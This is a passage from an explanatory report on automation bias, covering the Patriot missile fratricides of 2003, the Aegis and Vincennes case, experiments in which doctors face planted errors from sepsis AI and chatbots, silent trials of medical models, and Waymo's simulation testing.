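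The closest evidence is *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014), a study of 10 two-pilot crews in a simulated Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The aircraft was losing 1.5 kilograms of fuel per second, but failures in the automatic fuel management hid the leak, so the crews had to investigate it themselves. Crews did better when they combined good knowledge of the fuel system and its procedures with a suitable level of trust in the automation. The study did not train anyone, and with only 10 crews it can't separate the effect of trust from that of knowledge. But it suggests that pilots, like the British railway signallers, need to understand a system to judge when to rely on it.

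The Lion Air crew resisted MCAS more than 20 times, so overtrust in automation is a poor explanation for the MAX accidents. Their difficulty was telling which of many warnings and readings were false while the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down. The best-documented misjudgement of reliability was Boeing and the FAA's expectation that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it at once.

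The new way to silence stall warnings will make it more important for pilots to tell false warnings from genuine ones. Silencing a false warning removes a serious distraction, but a pilot who silences a genuine one could lose the aircraft. An airline could test whether crews can tell the difference by giving them the same stall warning in two simulator sessions, one with a faulty sensor and one with the aircraft actually approaching a stall, without telling them which to expect. Crews who had practised only with false warnings might do well in the first session and dangerously badly in the second.

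## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The US Army crews who operated the air-defence system had mainly rehearsed what to do when it worked, whereas airline pilots rehearse equipment failures. Investigators blamed equipment, communications and procedures as well as training, but the British and American inquiries agree that the crews had learned to trust the system's assessments.

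### What Patriot decides and what its crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station in a van. When the radar detects an object, software uses its flight path and other features to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery can also send a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a crew member authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a crew member stops it. The crew mainly contributes context, such as whether friendly aircraft are due to return and what other units can see.

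John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step, and the guidance changed after the war. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that Army guidance had made automatic mode the default by 2002.

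In 2003, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and certainly or probably stopped every one.

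Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. The two shoot-downs amounted to about 1 in 20,000 flights, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. The rates differ so much because real threats were rare.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed, and shot down the Tornado, killing both men on board.

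Patriot wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew also lacked information that could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power might not have responded in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board concluded that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew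 more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

This is a doubtful example of automation bias, because the crew did check. But their check added little, because Patriot's software already counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew's query mostly repeated that evidence. Training could have taught them that a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would fail both the software's test and their own.

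It is uncertain how much time the crew had. The British board says about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than 10 seconds, though the two may be counting from different moments. The board believed a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. A crew with a minute could have waited for a second classification, which would have been difficult in less than 10 seconds.

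### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. The Army's inquiry reports are classified, but Hawley's team had access to inquiry documents, and Hawley describes the following sequence:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time for a second look.
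2. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker as it approaches a target, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

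Ding (2024) adds in *Machine Failing* that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board instead describe Patriot misclassifying the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The Board also warns that there is often too little data to establish exactly what failed in these incidents.

If Hawley's later account is right, excessive trust doesn't explain this shoot-down well. Commanders had become wary of the automatic mode and added a safeguard against it. The safeguard failed because the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, that making a launcher ready would fire it. Rehearsing the new procedure even once with a false track would probably have exposed the problem.

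An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

### What the drills rewarded

According to the British board, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. The Defense Science Board likewise found that operators had learned to trust the software, under a largely automatic operating procedure suited to a heavy missile attack. These findings are too general to show whether friendly aircraft ever appeared in the drills, but they do indicate that crews had little practice at spotting false classifications.

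Such a drill can teach too much trust. Suppose a crew faces 20 tracks that Patriot has classified as missiles, and all 20 are missiles. A crew that fires at every one immediately gets a perfect score. Checking each track first would reveal no errors and take longer, so an instructor who values speed would mark down a crew that did it. Trainees who never see a staged failure learn to expect no errors, though frequent staged failures can lead them to expect too many.

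Hawley reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Instructors taught the air battle as a fixed routine, much as they taught crews to set up the equipment. Evaluations also tested only routine drills, but crews and commanders took good scores as proof of readiness for combat. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, point out that a trainee could pass every individual task and still not understand how to fight the air battle. They also saw many unit exercises in which trainees played through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback, so a crew could make a bad decision without finding out.

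Hawley and colleagues compared how long people trained before they qualified for similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | about 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | at least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller at an en route centre | 28–40 months |

The US Army figures are the shortest likely times, estimated from conversations with experts. More than half of the enlisted operators' 19-week course covered maintenance. The Israeli figure includes time served in a unit, and the comparison leaves out each group's error rate. It therefore can't show that longer training would have saved either aircraft. More hours of the same drills might have strengthened the habit of firing quickly.

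Hawley says that in both shoot-downs the crews did what they had learned to do. Their training seems to have carried over to the war, but they had learned a habit suited to a sky full of enemy missiles, and in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

The evidence that drills caused the excessive trust comes from investigations after the shoot-downs, with no comparison group. Patriot's reputation from 1991 and the Army's official guidance also encouraged that trust. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he may be inclined to see the shoot-downs as confirmation. But the British board had given no such warning and reached a similar conclusion about training.

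### Faults that tests had already found

Patriot's testers found the relevant fault, whereas Boeing's simulator trials missed the effects of a false sensor reading because nobody simulated one. A series of operational tests, in which soldiers use the equipment in realistic conditions, had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or procedures. Ding quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who says that testing had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

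Exercises had also exposed the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled why this had never led to a robust fix. Pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft, and Ding reports that the pilots feared flying near the radars. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot responded to such a lock by firing a missile at the Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

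Hawley identifies several reasons why the findings had so little effect:

- **Testers assumed that crews would compensate.** They expected operators to catch the classification errors that they knew about, but never tested whether operators could.
- **Officials relabelled the problem.** They commonly dismissed poor human performance as a training issue to fix later, and then mostly did not fix it.
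- **Nobody had to respond.** If a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator believed that it had no authority to demand the same from the commands responsible for training.

Hawley observed the last problem in a test after the war, but it helps explain how a fault could appear repeatedly without the people who had to work around it being told. A stress test that finds a fault can therefore still do harm if officials rely on the crew to work around the fault but never tell them about it.

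Better information might not have been enough. Ding doubts that even more experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk, because they had so little time and information to overrule Patriot. He places more of the blame on a development process that consulted operators only when it was too late to change the design. His argument is persuasive for the ghost track, which gave crews a false picture from the start, but less so for the Tornado, since the British board thought that waiting would probably have worked. However, a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is coming may lose the radar and their own lives, so waiting is good advice only if crews know which tracks to wait on.

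### The Navy's Aegis system

Aegis, a combat system on US Navy warships, can also identify threats and fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's guidance and drills favoured Patriot's decisions, while the Navy's favoured those of its sailors. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may not be working properly and advises getting as many air units as possible on the contact.

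The manual supports the contrast less well than it first appears, because it also says that sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF response does not come. A sailor following that rule in the position of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have fired too.

The two services also faced different tasks. A ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do, so the Army wanted automatic operation. A warship's combat information centre has room for a team, while two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. People's contributions may therefore have differed because of time and staffing as much as attitudes to automation.

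Greater human involvement did not prevent a much deadlier mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar, while also fighting Iranian boats. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people who learn to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. However, the manual they quote dates from three years after the disaster, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned.

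Ding gives more weight to the display. It didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings themselves during combat. In one reconstruction, Aegis also reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number may have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. If so, the crew didn't reject good advice from Aegis, and the incident is weak evidence of whether they trusted it too much or too little.

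The Navy's tests shared a weakness with the Army's drills. Three weeks after the disaster, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, published a report based on interviews it had finished months earlier. The report said that in trials of Aegis at sea, threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test range alerted crews that an attack was about to start. Crews could work out roughly when and where the threat would appear and what type it would be. Such trials cannot show how well a crew would identify an unexpected airliner.

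The comparison shows that an organisation can choose how much its operators decide, even when the automation is similar. One or two notorious accidents in each service cannot show that the Navy's choice produced better calibrated trust.

After the *Vincennes* disaster, the Navy spent more than 10 years researching its training. It concluded that Aegis operators needed practice adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley found no mention of the disaster in two decades of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

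### What changed in Patriot training

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on. Hawley and colleagues warned that adding the events of 2003 to drills would not be enough, because crews would come to treat them as two more routines. The Berlin experiments support this concern. Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to learn how reliable Patriot was in different situations and what caused its errors, though they doubted whether even well-prepared operators could always apply that knowledge.

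In a 2006 operational test, the Army tried out new Patriot software, which it had designed to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq, and a larger command post similar in concept to an Aegis combat information centre. Simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. But the soldiers taking part had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and organisers rewrote parts of the test to work around their weaknesses, so it was hard to tell whether the software, the command post or the preparation was at fault.

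In 2017, Hawley reported that the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right and had added oversight of decisions to fire. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees how to question Patriot's classifications. But courses were not substantially longer, most changes were additions to the old curriculum, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

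None of this shows whether crews' trust became better calibrated. A crew that has learned only to be suspicious would reject false tracks but might also hesitate over real missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every step.

The response to the F/A-18 shoot-down carried the same risk. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get this approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not need to stop any more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

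## Doctors given planted errors by medical AI

Patriot's testers relied on crews to catch classification errors without checking whether the crews could. Medical researchers can check whether doctors catch errors. They write an unsafe recommendation, show it to a doctor standing beside a mannequin and record what the doctor does, with no patient at risk. The most thorough work of this kind concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

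### Which advice counts as unsafe

Blood pressure often collapses in sepsis. Doctors treat this with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. A serious overdose or underdose of either can kill. The AI Clinician recommends doses of both. It used reinforcement learning to learn from hospital records which doses tended to lead to better outcomes for patients in a given condition. Its developers wrote in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. As a precaution, they let it choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

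Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, so researchers cannot mark the advice as just right or wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) counted a recommendation as unsafe if it was an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid, vasopressor or both. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that doctors who piloted the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

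The researchers wrote all of this advice themselves rather than taking any from the AI Clinician, and told the doctors so only afterwards. The real system can't choose treatments that doctors almost never give, so its mistakes would probably be less blatant. The researchers chose extreme errors to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice.

### Six patients in a simulated ward

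The same group had first tested doctors with vignettes (written case descriptions). AI advice shifted the doctors' prescriptions, but how useful they rated the AI's explanations poorly predicted what they did. In another vignette study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), intensive-care clinicians treated four sepsis patients with AI advice in several formats. The researchers avoided the name "AI Clinician" because some participants might have followed the debate about it.

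Vignettes are cheap and reach many doctors, but they leave out the bedside. Festor and colleagues brought 38 intensive-care physicians into a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse, played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients, and each case went as follows:

1. The physician examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
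2. A screen showed the AI's doses and four explanations for them.
3. The physician said how far they agreed and prescribed again.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The last question distinguishes doctors who thought the AI's dose was dangerous from those who only preferred a different one. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, but the first was always safe, to establish some trust. The doctors knew that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

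| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 152 | 76 |
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The physicians would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues also give a rejection rate of 92%, but they count every request for a senior opinion as a rejection. A senior doctor probably would have stopped the unsafe dose. However, physicians had wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so many of these requests were not a reaction to the AI. The 92% rate also applies only if a senior colleague is free. Junior physicians asked for help in 70% of cases and senior ones in 28%, so the safety of juniors'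 decisions depends heavily on who else is on shift.

The physicians could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, with a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.5. But they were also willing to stop a good deal of safe advice, which would matter more in a real hospital, where unsafe advice should be much rarer than one in three. Suppose 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe. At the rates in the table, physicians would stop about 8 of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so about 97% of their interventions would be against safe advice. This needn't harm anyone, because the physician's own dose may be just as good. But the hospital would get little benefit from the system, and physicians might stop paying attention long before they had seen all 10 unsafe doses.

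A physician could refuse an overdose advised by the AI and still move some way towards it. The researchers measured the influence of advice as the final dose minus the first dose, divided by the advised dose minus the first dose. If a physician first prescribes 0.2, sees advice of 0.6 and settles on 0.28, the influence is 0.08 / 0.4, or 0.2. By this measure, unsafe advice was not significantly less influential than safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring.

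For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but a vignette on a screen would miss this kind of failure.

The suite was much calmer than a real ward. Nobody had to hurry or look after other patients, and each patient needed only one decision. The task was also slightly unfamiliar, because intensive-care doctors normally set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. A tired doctor with other emergencies might well stop fewer than 83% of unsafe doses.

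### Where the doctors looked

Glasses with one camera facing outwards and one pointed at each eye recorded what the physicians looked at. The software counted fixations, moments when the eye holds still on something. It worked properly for only 19 of the 38 physicians.

Nagendran and colleagues found that the AI screen drew 962 fixations on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient when the advice was unsafe. An explanation received about a quarter more fixations with unsafe advice than with safe advice (94 on average, compared with 75). This difference was not significant either, but the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to establish one.

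The explanations covered how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important pieces of patient data, and three influential past cases. For each patient, they were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They could therefore do little to help a doctor distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice, which makes the experiment a poor test of whether good explanations would help. It does show that the physicians rejected most unsafe advice without obvious help from the explanations they saw. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at them.

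An extreme dose attracts attention, but an AI's failure to flag a problem reduces it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of people reading breast X-rays. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, they looked less, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. This is an omission error, like missing a fault because the Berlin life-support aid gave no alarm.

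Radiologists also often accept a wrong suggestion that looks plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The AI's suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The 83% from the sepsis simulation therefore applies to errors most doctors would find glaring, and is weak evidence about subtler ones.

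### Mistakes from a real model

Planted errors also reflect what researchers imagine will go wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) instead used a working model's own mistakes. They first compared its recommendations with the treatment 6,928 past patients had received. Overall, following the model appeared to give better outcomes than the original doctors' choices. The advantage disappeared among the patients doctors would most want help with, those who had abnormal signs in several organ systems or a wide range of reasonable treatments.

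The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician saw the AI's advice on all but one case. A panel of five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. When the AI recommended a single treatment, they did so 56.3% of the time, even though always following the recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. The improvement was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that poor advice did not make their decisions worse.

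The physicians managed this even though they adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. The treatments lay on a grid, with fluid along one axis and vasopressor along the other, and physicians more often chose a square next to the recommended one when the advice was poor. In those cases, an adjacent square was also far more likely to be optimal than one further away. Some physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them reconsider the patient.

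Doctors can follow advice in part, which complicates any analysis that treats rejecting advice as giving the opposite answer. Moving partway towards an extreme overdose is dangerous, while slightly correcting a mediocre recommendation may produce a better plan than either the doctor or the AI had. Researchers who record only whether the doctor accepted the advice will miss both outcomes.

Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose optimally in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation, even though the list should have left them freer to think for themselves.

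### Trained physicians and a flawed chatbot

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether planted errors still mislead doctors who have had AI training. Their 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

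Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ordinary reference material and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the suggestions unaltered for 22 physicians. For the other 22, they inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments marked the answers, giving credit for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

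| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that automation bias persists after this training. Without an untrained group for comparison, it doesn't show whether the training reduced the bias, or by how much.

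The table also understates the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because the scores average over three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, correct first choices fell by about 37 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

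However, the wrong suggestions may not account for all of the drop. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and in the three altered cases the second group received a wrong suggestion and also went without the right one. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of missing good advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) did include a group without AI explanations in their study of 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. This suggests that bad advice does cause harm, although novices are probably easier to mislead than qualified doctors.

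The cases were fictitious, and half of them included an error, a much higher rate than a physician would expect from a current model. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so doctors may do worse than this when errors are rare. The sample was also small, with 44 participants in the results. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, lists 50 enrolled.

### Taking good advice as well as refusing bad

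*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that access to a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when it was wrong and they were right.

These averages conceal a large difference between answers with and without a supporting citation:

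| Model's answer | Took good advice | Held out against bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when it came with a citation. They accepted good advice 77% of the time and bad advice 65% of the time when it was cited, compared with 34% and 8% when it wasn't, so the gap was 12 percentage points with citations and 26 without. Cited answers may have differed in other ways, but these results don't suggest that citations helped physicians tell good advice from bad.

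Trust had a similar effect in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which used a simulated assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A course that made doctors more wary could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more correct ones.

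*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found this trade-off between individuals. In a task about art, people who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The pattern was weaker in dermatology, where participants took only 10% of the good advice that could have corrected them and resisted 85% of the bad advice.

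### Trials of training

No trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to a full course on AI errors, or to practice with feedback on them, and then measured both rates. The closest experiments randomise smaller interventions.

A general disclaimer had little effect in a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026). More specific information may work better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, university students played clinicians looking for an invented disease, and those who learned the AI's error rate picked up less of its bias.

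Qazi's group has since tested an on-screen cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians had received AI training, and ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

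The traffic light shows physicians which particular cases to doubt, much like the display that showed Woroch and colleagues' participants when their routing tool was reliable. But testing it with planted errors may make it look more effective than it is, because other models can easily disagree with a planted error but may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. The overall score also doesn't show whether the traffic light led physicians to reject good advice.

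The evidence for courses is weaker. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* tested general practitioners and internists before and after a course. The share who thought that well-used AI was over 80% accurate nearly tripled, which improves calibration only if the AI is that accurate on the cases those doctors see. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year medical students a lecture and then an exercise with a chatbot. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice. The Berlin experiments make that proposal reasonable, but they also suggest that doctors would learn mainly about the kind of error they had practised on.

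### Silent trials

A silent trial runs a system on live patients but hides its output from clinicians. Like a sandbox, it keeps the system's errors from doing harm, but the patients, equipment and missing data are real. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, clinicians may act on the output under supervision.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its developers measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to one without. The AUC was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

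No planted error would have revealed that fault, because nobody knew to plant it. A silent trial also shows how often errors really occur, which a simulation that makes two of six doses unsafe cannot do. It can cover many cases with little extra work for clinicians. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital stored hidden predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with how long the children stayed.

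Silent trials don't show how doctors respond to AI advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out that hiding the output from radiologists eliminated the risk of automation bias. Hiding it also made the bias impossible to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places studies of automation bias and overrides after the silent stage, once clinicians can see the advice. Good performance on records doesn't guarantee benefit either. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that did well on past data but made outcomes worse in use.

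Treatment advice is harder to check than a prediction. Doctors eventually find out whether an infant's kidney was blocked, so they can compare the hidden prediction with the outcome. But a sepsis patient receives only the doctor's dose, so nobody sees what the AI's dose would have done. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated its effect by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the model would have chosen, but such estimates become unreliable when few doctors chose anything similar. The most unusual recommendations, which may be the most dangerous, are therefore the hardest to judge from records.

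Hospitals could combine the two methods. They would record the system's real errors during a silent trial, at least those that later came to light, and instructors could plant these in a simulated ward instead of invented ones. Doctors would then practise on mistakes as subtle as those they will meet at work, and could learn from the trial's log how rare such mistakes are.

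## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Simulating one patient with sepsis takes a room, a mannequin and a researcher to play the nurse, but a driverless-car company can simulate millions of drives. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has probably simulated more driving than anyone else. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars drive millions of miles a week on public roads, and it has simulated tens of billions of miles.

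On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions all over the affected area, and some blocked emergency crews. The cars could handle a dark traffic light, and usually did, but they failed because too many needed a person to respond at the same time. Nobody measured whether trust in the cars became better calibrated, so the case is evidence only about which faults simulation finds and how a system behaves in a real crisis.

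### How engineers simulate driving

The simplest way to test a new version of the software in simulation is to replay a recorded drive and see what the software would have done. But the other traffic follows the recording whatever the simulated car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, a van behind it does not slow down. Waymo calls this open-loop simulation and considers it insufficient. In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

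Engineers can also alter a recorded scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes changing the weather, the time of day, the other road users and the traffic lights, then generating what the car's cameras and laser sensors would have detected. One awkward left turn can become hundreds of tests, including some at night, in rain or with a faster oncoming car.

A third method generates events that no Waymo car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, which adapts a Google DeepMind system for generating interactive 3D environments. Its published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can also use it to replay a real drive with a different decision, for instance to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Long scenes take more computing and the picture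 becomes less stable, so Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for them.

Waymo uses a program called the Critic to look for poor driving, both in simulation and on the road. Waymo says that without a good critic the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so all three could miss a situation that the model represents badly. Human engineers and a separate safety check in the car reduce this risk.

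Generated crash scenarios can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that existing methods may produce crashes in which other drivers stay aggressive throughout, never react to the emergency, or move in ways that real vehicles can't. Doing well against such drivers doesn't show that a car can cope with an ordinary one who notices the danger late and brakes hard. The paper's method retrieves real crashes that resemble the scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

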